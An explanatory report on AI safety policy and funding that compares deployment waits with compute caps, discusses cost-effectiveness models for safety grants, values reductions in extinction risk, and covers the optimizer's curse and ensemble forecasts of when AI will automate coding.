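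The year comes from comparing a severe cap with a mild wait, so it doesn't show that caps work better in general. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* floated a far stricter wait, under which companies could use only AIs at least nine months old for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better, but said they might well change their minds. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait does more in the long run.

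The number of days is much less reliable than the ranking. In the example, changing one ratio from 1.25 to 2 more than doubles the delay to the fifth model, and nobody has measured that ratio well. The ratio depends on how much each new AI adds to research, which the AI Futures Model had badly underestimated a few weeks earlier. "A few months" would be a fairer summary than the headline figure of 126 days, which is far more precise than the evidence supports.

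Even a rough estimate can be enough to answer some questions. Amodei hopes that slower development will provide an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not. Their estimate would have to be about three times too low for a 60-day wait to add one year, and nearly six times too low for it to add two.

A simple calculation without the takeoff model supports the same conclusion. A company can always sit out the wait and then use its newest AI, so each wait delays the next model by at most its own length. Häggström, who considers Anthropic's promise hopelessly inadequate, supposes that AI might need six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days of delay, even if the researchers achieved nothing during them, and six of 60 days would add at most 360. Six waits of 90 days could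 add up to 540 days, but the delay would reach a year only if research lost about two thirds of its speed during the waits. More generations would raise these limits.

The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, because his proposal includes other measures and allows an agency to extend the wait. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

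The AI Futures Project also points out that a waiting period has its largest effect when takeoff is fast, which is when the project thinks the risk is greatest. If AI adds little to AI research, the rule causes little delay and imposes little burden. People who disagree about the speed of takeoff could therefore all accept the rule, so the case for adopting some waiting period is more robust than any estimate of its effect.

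### What the estimates leave out

Lifland assumes that the rule covers every improvement, which removes a loophole in Amodei's version. That version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by upgrading its research AI in many small steps, none of which counts as significant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up.

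The delay also depends on when the waiting period starts. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the wait began at the first checkpoint, much of it could be over before the model was finished. annawang proposes a separate wait for each checkpoint, starting when the developer files a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. Developers could still use a checkpoint to train the next one during the wait, because blocking this would encourage them to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Blocking it would also let improved algorithms accumulate unused, which could cause a sudden jump later.

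Auditors would also have to check that companies comply, by looking at what an AI was doing and deciding whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the web edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, warn that a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They list deception by executives, conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, and staff classifying capabilities work as something else. Their basic auditing scheme would not withstand that pressure, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

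Rival companies could weaken the policy without cheating. If Anthropic alone waits, a competitor with equally good AI can still reach each milestone on its original date, so Anthropic's promise would not necessarily delay the arrival of the capability. If a rule restricts only a developer's own use of its model, outside customers could also still use the model for their own AI research.

An American law would bind all the leading American companies but not Chinese ones. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at 4 to 8 months. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. By that estimate, the United States could delay for a few months without losing its lead, but a domestic policy could add at most about a year of delay. Parrack (2026) is more optimistic,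 arguing in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China and might lose little or no speed overall.

The estimated delay also doesn't account for how people use the time. Anthropic's promise restricts only capabilities research, so its safety researchers can presumably use a new model from the first day. That could give them a two-week head start with each model.

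*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cut the chance from 75% to 51% when Gan assumed a 75% chance at full speed, and from 25% to 14% when Gan assumed 25%. The best rule tested that also took computing power from capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

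Gan chose the starting probabilities, and the size of the improvement depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. But in the model, taking computing power from customers greatly reduces risk without changing the dates of new capabilities, so a funder who ranked policies by days of delay would give this one a score of zero.

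## How far can estimates of a grant's value be trusted?

A funder choosing between a safety laboratory, a training course and a campaign for new laws needs a common measure of what each grant achieves per dollar, which days of delay don't provide. AI safety funders do make such per-dollar estimates, but they rarely decide by these estimates alone.

### How AI safety funders use numbers

Global health funders rely much more heavily on numbers. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates how much good health programmes do per dollar and supports those above a threshold. In 2026 it lowered that threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, and Coefficient Giving lowered its own threshold from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000.

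AI safety has no such evaluator. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone had estimated, for example, how much a $10 million donation to a given organisation would reduce extinction risk. Michael Dickens, who builds models of this kind, replied that nobody could do it with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said that anyone making even a very rough estimate would have to make up the most uncertain inputs, and that other people's inputs would give radically different results.

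Others gave practical reasons. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before moving to AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that one study behind GiveWell's recommendations took eight years to complete. In AI safety, a line of research can go out of fashion in less time, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. A staff member at Manifund, a charitable funding platform, added that people in a small field don't like to criticise one another in public, and that large funders gain little by publishing their analyses. Manifund has since helped publish one such analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety.

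A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, told Trazzi that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates. But Longview's *Grantmaking* lists cost-effectiveness as only one of nine questions staff ask early in an investigation. Others are about how competent the people involved are and what would happen without the grant. Longview recommends a grant if at least two of its staff consider it exceptional, and gives donors numerical predictions of the results.

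Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, examined this process for Giving What We Can, which promotes effective donations and had started the fund itself, a conflict of interest that Townsend discloses. The investigations impressed him, but he found that Longview had no clear metric for the benefit of a grant and no defined bar for funding one. Staff ranked the options informally. They checked their predictions only when they considered renewing a grant, so they learned little about their accuracy on grants that ended. Townsend could not tell whether an extra dollar would do more good at Longview's fund or at the Long-Term Future Fund, a similar fund that does score its grants. Giving What We Can planned to split its money equally between the two.

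Coefficient Giving relies even more on individual judgement. It committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. A new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

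Coefficient Giving's staff still make rough calculations of scale and cost-effectiveness. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes a tool that drafts these calculations from a grant idea for the investigator to check. But co-founder Cari Tuna said in an interview with Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving manages uncertainty largely by hiring expert grantmakers and trusting their judgement.

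A common unit would at least let funders compare their guesses. *My cost-effectiveness unit* proposes one, in which a grant scores 1 if it improves the future by 1% for every $5 billion spent. Suppose electing a politician who champions AI safety would improve the future by 0.25%, the post's example figure. A $1 million donation to the campaign would then score 1 if it raised the chance of winning by 0.08 percentage points. Around 2020, the minimum cost-effectiveness Open Philanthropy had in mind for very large grants against extinction was one world saved per $200 trillion, which scores 0.0025. Open Philanthropy meant this as a weak lower bound, and a grant 100 times as cost-effective would still score only 0.25.

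### A model of training programmes

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published one of the few detailed models of this kind, along with the code. CAIS used it to compare programmes that bring people into AI safety research, and described it as a starting point for discussion. The model's inputs are now more than three years old.

The model measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how AI copes with inputs designed to fool it. The work has to take place now, because the model counts research a year from now as worth 20% less. For each participant, the model calculates:

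QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral covers 60 years. Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of someone's work relative to an hour of a research scientist's. CAIS set it at 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or a doctoral student. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

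CAIS illustrated the method with an imaginary programme that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. If each spends 1% of a 60-year career on relevant research instead of none, each adds 0.6 QARYs before discounting. The programme produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for school pupils | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
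| Funding a doctoral student for 5 years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a research scientist for 1 year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

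Among the options aimed at professionals, the estimates range from 35 QARYs per million dollars for the doctoral student to 3,300 for the workshop and far more for the social event. Most of the difference comes from the cost per person. The event cost about $15 per attendee, while the scientist cost $500,000. CAIS assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, but this hundredfold advantage did not offset the difference in cost.

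The benefit of a cheap programme comes from a tiny change in what many people do afterwards. For the prize, CAIS assumed that 2% of the later research by scientists, professors and doctoral students would move to the prize's subject, which raised the average relevance of their work from 5.05 to 5.15. If the true share were 1%, most of the benefit would halve. Nobody had measured this share, so CAIS asked practitioners for their impressions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. It acknowledged that this method was not robust and recommended that later evaluations compare participants' research records with those of a control group.

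CAIS also calculated that switching between two plausible views of which research is relevant could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold. The social event would still match the scientist if its result were 170 times too high, but the uncertainty about relevance is larger than that.

A reader who examined the code was surprised that one social event could add about half a research year per attendee, and traced most of the benefit to a line that seemed to give 103 people an extra 0.2 QARYs each. The reader asked where the 0.2 came from. The same calculation divided the total by 400 attendees, although the code elsewhere produced an average of about 312. If 312 is correct, the gain per attendee should be 28% larger. The unexplained 0.2 matters much more, because it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

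Comparisons between similar programmes are more reliable than the absolute figures. Discounting and career changes cut the results for all three professional programmes about 14-fold, so their order stayed the same. But the discount affects the choice between professionals and students, who may need eight years to finish a doctorate. At CAIS's rate, six research years eight years from now are worth one today. Someone who thought research would become 20% more valuable each year, because researchers will have better AI systems to study, would consider just 0.23 research years then to be worth one today. The value of training students differs 26-fold between the two views.

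The model also assumes that human research stays useful for decades. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as several forecasters now expect, an undergraduate who entered one of these programmes in 2023 will not have finished a doctorate by then. Most of the benefit CAIS calculated for student programmes would disappear, even if the model's other inputs were accurate.

QARYs measure work done, so even a correct count would not show how much safer the world had become. A year of research that produces a breakthrough counts the same as a year that fails, and work by politicians and campaigners counts as zero. CAIS chose the measure partly because converting research into reduced risk would have required strong assumptions, so a funder who wants to compare research with policy has to make those assumptions. A funder also cannot buy 29,000 QARYs for $1 million, because that would take 192 social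 events and the conference happens once a year.

### What is a reduction in extinction risk worth?

Even if a funder knows how much a grant would reduce the risk of human extinction, they can't compare it with a grant in another field without putting a value on the future that extinction would destroy. Many people who care about future generations consider that value astronomical, and think that a higher risk makes work to reduce it more valuable. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad shows that both conclusions depend on what happens to the risk in later centuries.

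His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. A grant lowers this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If people survive it, the expected value of that century and all later ones is v / r. So the grant is worth:

(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. With a 20% risk per century, a 10% cut adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century, and survivors can expect five centuries in total, so the cut is worth 0.1 centuries. With a 2% risk, the same cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survivors can expect 50 centuries, so it is still worth 0.1. That is an enormous benefit, equal to ten years of life for everyone alive, but it isn't astronomical. A grant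 that cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth only a trillionth of a century.

Reducing this century's risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last another 1,000, so the same cut of two percentage points is worth 20 centuries, 200 times as much as before. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk stays at 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

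| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for two dangerous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

Other changes to the equations matter less while the risk stays high. At a risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5 centuries if the value of each century grows linearly, and 4.5 if it grows quadratically. Without growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only 0.56. But at a constant risk of 0.2%, the linear and quadratic versions give 50 and 49,950 for the one-century cut, so the assumption about growth becomes decisive.

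Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough, soon enough. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser, but he finds their accounts too vague to support a drop of several orders of magnitude. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which richer societies spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption creates the danger in that model, while the dangers that worry most people come from technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, although countries have little incentive to pay for safety that benefits everyone.

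He sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. This is a serious gap for anyone applying his result to AI safety, because many people in the field expect advanced AI either to cause a catastrophe or to help prevent later ones. If they are right, the dangerous period is short and the figures on the left of the table apply.

Cutting risk now can be very valuable even if a funder thinks the danger will probably persist. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only for someone who gives almost no probability to risks ever falling close to zero. With a 10% chance that the later risk is 0.1% per century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, the cut is worth about 2.1 centuries instead of 0.1. Even a 1% chance that the later risk is one in a million per century raises the value to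 200 centuries. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of that value comes from one unlikely scenario, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 1% chance of it from a 0.01% chance.

Averaging has a similar effect when people disagree about a constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that one economist's estimate of the yearly risk of extinction, 0.1%, may be at least ten times too high. The future would last 1,000 years on average at a yearly risk of 0.1%, and 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who found the two risks equally credible would expect it to last 5,500 years, which matches a constant risk of about 0.018%, much closer to the lower estimate. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, discusses settling space as a possible way out of the dangerous period, though settlements might not be safe from a hostile AI.

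A funder may not need to know whether the future is astronomically valuable to justify spending far more on AI safety than people do now. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* reports that, in a 2025 paper by the economist Charles Jones, even a person who cares only about their own consumption and ignores all future generations should give up 1% to 15% of their income to reduce the risk from AI. (EA stands for effective altruism.) Jones's range still depends on how much the spending would lower the risk, which CAIS avoided estimating.

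### When should a funder spend?

Money a funder keeps can grow, but it can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened. Models of this trade-off depend on assumptions about timelines and other people's work.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that success depends on the logarithm of total effort, so an extra unit of work helps less when others will do more. He then built two models that deliberately err in opposite directions. In one, work today has no effect on how much work others do later:

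value of early work / value of later work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of usefulness × ratio of total resources

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave a median estimate that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI. They also thought that work today was 1.5 times as useful for the early case, because its needs are easier to foresee, and that the later case would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI.

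In the other model, work attracts more work, and a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on how much it will receive in future. The researchers thought the later problem had received three times as much. This gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on early AI was about two thirds as valuable as work on the later problem. The first model used the same probabilities but led to the opposite recommendation.

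The inputs produced an even wider range. The first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. But at the median values of the other inputs, both models favour work on early AI if early AI is more than a third as likely as later AI. Forecasts have moved so far since 2015 that most people in the field would now say it is well over a third as likely. New evidence about one input has therefore largely settled a question that seemed to depend on the choice of model.

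Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked what share of its capital a funder should spend each year before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. In their model, money earns a return until the funder spends it on research or on influence over AI developers. Both have diminishing returns, and for research they assumed that doubling a year's spending adds only 23% more progress. Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, through the same kind of production function that takeoff modellers use for labour and computing power. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps most in the middle and little at either end. A computer searches for the spending plan that gives the highest chance of a good outcome, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

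| Median arrival of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% to 6.5% |

These rates are averages for 2022 to 2030, and all exceed the 3% or less that Cook and Corlouer believed AI safety funders were spending. If AGI is close, a harder safety problem raises the best spending rate, because the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve in time. If AGI is far away, a harder problem lowers the rate, because the funder does better to save first.

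The model has about 40 adjustable parameters. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, but sometimes no more. Cook and Corlouer warn that the model assumes funders can't change the arrival date, that it leaves out most research other people pay for, and that the computer may not have found the best plan.

The wealth available for effective altruism was estimated at $32.3 billion and assumed to keep growing smoothly. But $17 billion of it belonged to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and the assumption failed the next month when his company collapsed. The giving pledges of 2026 could increase the total just as abruptly.

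An earlier model gave much lower spending rates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends spending about 3% a year as the median date for AGI approaches, and *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which describes the same model, notes that the rate stays below 5% even on aggressive timelines. The models' different goals probably explain part of the gap. Money left over after AGI can still do good in the earlier model but has no value in Cook and Corlouer's, so their model penalizes oversaving more.

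Both models imply that a funder who expects AGI sooner should spend faster, and that advice is safer to rely on than any particular spending rate. The exact rate may not matter much. Cook and Corlouer found that their best plan usually improved the chance of success by only 5% to 15%, in relative terms, compared with spending each year's investment growth. That growth started at 20% a year in their model, so the simple plan already spent quickly.

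Spending faster also requires projects worth funding. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. It also says that its impact is limited mainly by its own staff's time, which neither spending model includes. The best use of the money also depends on when AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that detailed plans using existing techniques are most valuable if it arrives soon, while building up AI safety research in China is more valuable if it arrives later.

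### The optimizer's curse

A funder who chooses the grant with the highest estimate will also tend to overestimate its value, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose a funder compares 20 grants that are all worth 1, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will be about 1.9 on average, because it has the largest upward error, so the funder will expect nearly twice what the grant is worth.

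| Equal grants compared | Average of the highest estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, gave the effect its name and showed that it arises whenever people choose by uncertain estimates. Their simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options worth nothing and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option then disappoints by 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when the options really do differ in value, because the best one more often wins on merit. (A simulation error had made some of the original figures wrong, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* replaced them without changing this conclusion.)

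The curse is worse when some estimates are much less certain than others, because a very uncertain estimate is more likely to be far too high. In the CAIS comparison, the social event ranked first, and its estimated benefit depended on an unexplained figure. This is the pattern the curse would produce, though it doesn't prove the estimate was too high.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the funder would have believed without it. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a method that treats the options as members of a group and draws each estimate towards the group's average. For normal distributions, the formula is:

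corrected value = prior mean + weight × (estimate − prior mean)

weight = (prior spread)² / ((prior spread)² + (error spread)²)

The prior mean is the value of a typical grant, the prior spread is how much grants' true values vary, and the error spread is how far estimates tend to be from the true value. Both spreads are standard deviations. Suppose a typical grant is worth 1, with a prior spread of 0.5, and an analyst estimates that a new grant is worth 4, with an error spread of 1. The weight on the estimate is 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2, so the corrected value is 1 + 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 1.6.

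The correction can change which grant ranks first. A second grant with an estimate of 2 and an error spread of 0.2 has a weight of 0.86 and a corrected value of 1.9, so the funder should prefer it to the grant with the estimate of 4. If all the estimates were equally uncertain, the correction would lower the highest ones without changing the order.

The formula assumes that each estimate has a separate error. AI safety estimates often share errors, because analysts use the same timelines and the same judgements about which research matters. If a common assumption makes 20 estimates three times too high, their average is also three times too high, and drawing each estimate towards that average removes none of the shared error. The average of 20 estimates with separate errors of 1 would miss by about 0.22, but it would miss by about 0.81 if most of the error were shared (0.8 shared and 0.6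 separate, which also combine to 1).

A shared error does little harm when the funder is only ranking the 20 grants, because it affects them all alike. It does far more harm when the funder compares them with grants in another field or decides how much to spend in total. To detect the error, the funder needs evidence that doesn't depend on the shared assumption, such as the results of past grants.

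### The case against taking estimates literally

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and later of Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case against taking expected-value estimates literally in a 2011 essay for GiveWell. He objected to choosing whichever option has the highest estimated expected good, because this rule doesn't favor options with better evidence. Under that rule, a donor who could certainly save one life should instead follow a wild guess that the same money might save two. If donors followed the rule, charities would have little reason to be open about their work, and donors little reason to investigate it.

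His answer was the Bayesian correction. An enormous estimate based on weak evidence has a very wide margin of error, so it should hardly change what the donor already believed. Karnofsky later also recommended considering a decision from several angles and limiting the influence of each, so that one extreme number can't outweigh everything else. That advice applies directly to the value of 200 centuries in the discussion of extinction, which came almost entirely from a 1% chance of a very safe future.

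The correction is only as good as the prior, however, and AI safety has few completed grants to base one on. The shape of the prior matters as much as its average. In the example above, a grant truly worth 4 is six standard deviations above the mean, so the funder has assumed that fewer than one grant in 500 million is that good. Exceptional grants are more common than that in philanthropy. Longview Philanthropy describes its approach as "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for the sake of a few huge successes. Karnofsky endorsed this approach at Open Philanthropy, so his argument is not a case against risky grants.

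If grants differ by multiples, the same formula applies to the logarithms of their values. Suppose a typical programme yields 100 QARYs per million dollars, programmes commonly differ tenfold, and estimates commonly err tenfold. The weight on the estimate is then a half, and CAIS's 29,000 for the social event becomes √(100 × 29,000), or about 1,700, which is far lower but still excellent. Someone who thought grants rarely differed by more than a factor of two would cut it to little more than 100. Both adjustments follow Karnofsky's advice, so the advice alone doesn't settle whether to fund the event.

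Defenders of explicit models accept that the numbers are rough. Dickens told Trazzi that such estimates are still underrated, and that people in AI safety should put more work into quantifying their beliefs. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda thought a general ranking was hopeless but saw some promise in estimates with explicit assumptions about the world, which readers who share those assumptions can use. CAIS argued that a model shows which assumption underlies a disagreement. In its own model, for example, the choice between students and professionals depends largely on whether research is worth more now or later.

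The curse also affects judgements made without a model. A grantmaker who picks the most exciting of 20 proposals is also selecting for overestimates, and nobody else can see how large the error is. The reader who questioned the 0.2 in CAIS's code could do so because it was written down, and would have had no such number to check if a colleague had just had a good feeling about a social event. Making errors easier to check is a strong reason to write estimates down, even for a funder who then overrules them.

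Grantmakers can reasonably use these estimates to reject grants that look poor under every plausible input, and to find the input most worth checking. The estimates are far too rough to choose between two AI safety grants whose values differ by a factor of two or three, unless the grants are so similar that most errors cancel. Estimates for a social event and a research scientist have too little in common for most errors to cancel, and estimates for research and lobbying have even less in common.

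Better evidence would let funders rely on their estimates more. In the worked example, halving the error spread from 1 to 0.5 raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 and the corrected value from 1.6 to 2.5. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests getting such evidence cheaply by comparing people a fellowship barely accepted with people it barely rejected. If the two groups go on to do much the same work, the fellowship probably adds little for people near the cut-off. The method needs many applicants, perhaps from several years, so it could test a training programme but not a single campaign for a law.

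## Does combining several models give a more reliable answer?

Funders who can't get better evidence for one estimate can still collect more estimates. By late 2026, they could consult several models of when AI will take over coding or AI research, and they might hope that combining the models would be more reliable than using any one of them. A set of models that people compare or combine is called an ensemble. An ensemble helps most when its models make different mistakes, and combining them carelessly can make a forecast less useful.

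### Mixtures and weights

A weighted mixture combines the models' whole probability distributions:

p(t) = w₁p₁(t) + w₂p₂(t) + … + wₙpₙ(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that model i gives to year t, and the weights add up to 1. Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation produced such a mixture, because each run drew one of three growth patterns at random.

Averaging dates can produce a year that is unlikely under every model. According to METR, changing one disputed parameter in the AI Futures Model can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If we treat those two settings as separate models with equal weights, each with a standard deviation of two years, the average date is mid-2038, but the probability of a date between 2036 and 2041 is only about 1 in 30,000. A funder who prepared for 2038 would almost certainly be years too early or too late. The median is also a poor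 summary, because it moves from about 2031 to about 2046 when the early model's weight falls from 55% to 45%.

Someone still has to choose the weights. Bayesian model averaging calculates them from data:

wᵢ ∝ P(model i) × P(data | model i)

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by how probable it seemed beforehand and how probable it made the data later observed. This assumes that one of the candidate models is true. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) says statisticians call a problem M-open when a true model exists but nobody can specify it. AI forecasting surely belongs in that class. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) calls Bayesian model averaging flawed in such cases and recommends stacking, which chooses the weights that best predict observations left out when fitting the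 models.

Suppose one model gives each new AI system a 20% chance of beating the trend, and another gives it 80%. If 52 of the next 100 systems beat the trend, both models are badly wrong. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian model averaging gives the second model 256 times the weight of the first (4⁵² / 4⁴⁸) and forecasts an 80% chance that the next system will beat the trend. Stacking instead gives the second model 53% of the weight and forecasts a 52% chance.

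*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes using stacking to weight candidate models written by a language model, since there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them. There is also no reason to expect the true model to be among candidates written by people.

Stacking requires known outcomes to score models against, however, and no Automated Coder exists yet. Forecasters could instead score their models on next quarter's benchmarks, but models that agree over a few months can still predict arrival dates decades apart. Forecasters therefore set the weights in AI timelines mostly by judgement. An analyst can avoid choosing weights by reporting only the earliest and latest dates the models give. This avoids false precision, but a single outlying model can make the range arbitrarily wide.

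### How much averaging helps

If n models are equally good and their errors are equally correlated, the variance of their average's error is:

s²(c + (1 − c)/n)

Here s² is the error variance of one model and c is the correlation between any two models' errors. Adding models shrinks the second part but not the first. The table gives the variance of the average as a percentage of one model's variance.

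| Correlation of errors | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 37% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% | 80% |

If the errors of three models have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the models reduces the variance by only 13% compared with using one model, and the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, by 7%. Adding seven more models would reduce the error only slightly further.

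Shared errors also make models agree more closely. If each model typically misses by three years, two models with independent errors will typically differ by 4.2 years, while two whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 will typically differ by only 1.9 years. Readers should therefore expect related models to agree closely, whether they are right or wrong.

Even so, averaging usually helps. For any set of forecasts:

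squared error of the average = average squared error − variance among the forecasts

So the average can't do worse than its members do on average, although it can do worse than the best of them. Suppose two forecasts are 2028 and 2032 and the event happens in 2031. The average squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the variance between the forecasts is 4, and the average forecast of 2030 has a squared error of 1. (This doesn't rescue the 2038 average, because a funder facing two possible deadlines cares about more than squared error.)

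Evidence from practice also supports averaging. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) cites two reviews of combined forecasts. One, by J. Scott Armstrong (2001), covered 30 comparisons and found that simple averages reduced errors by about 12.5% (range 3% to 24%). By the formula above, averaging five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 would give about the same reduction. Most of this evidence comes from fields such as economics and business, where forecasters learn the outcome fairly soon. These results are a good reason to average AI forecasts rather than rely on a favourite, but they don't suggest the improvement will be large.

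### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a small ensemble to its model. The forecasters considered the model's reliance on time horizon a weakness, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two alternatives to the time-horizon method and call all three "anchors".

The first new anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time of the extra part at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The extra part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

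| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed, the full model's median | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |

The date barely depends on the threshold, which is an advantage over time horizon. It depends more on measurements of uplift, which are still poor. Anthropic's staff surveys implied that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every 2 months, or every 3.5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The top of the range in a METR study was an uplift of 1.2, though METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

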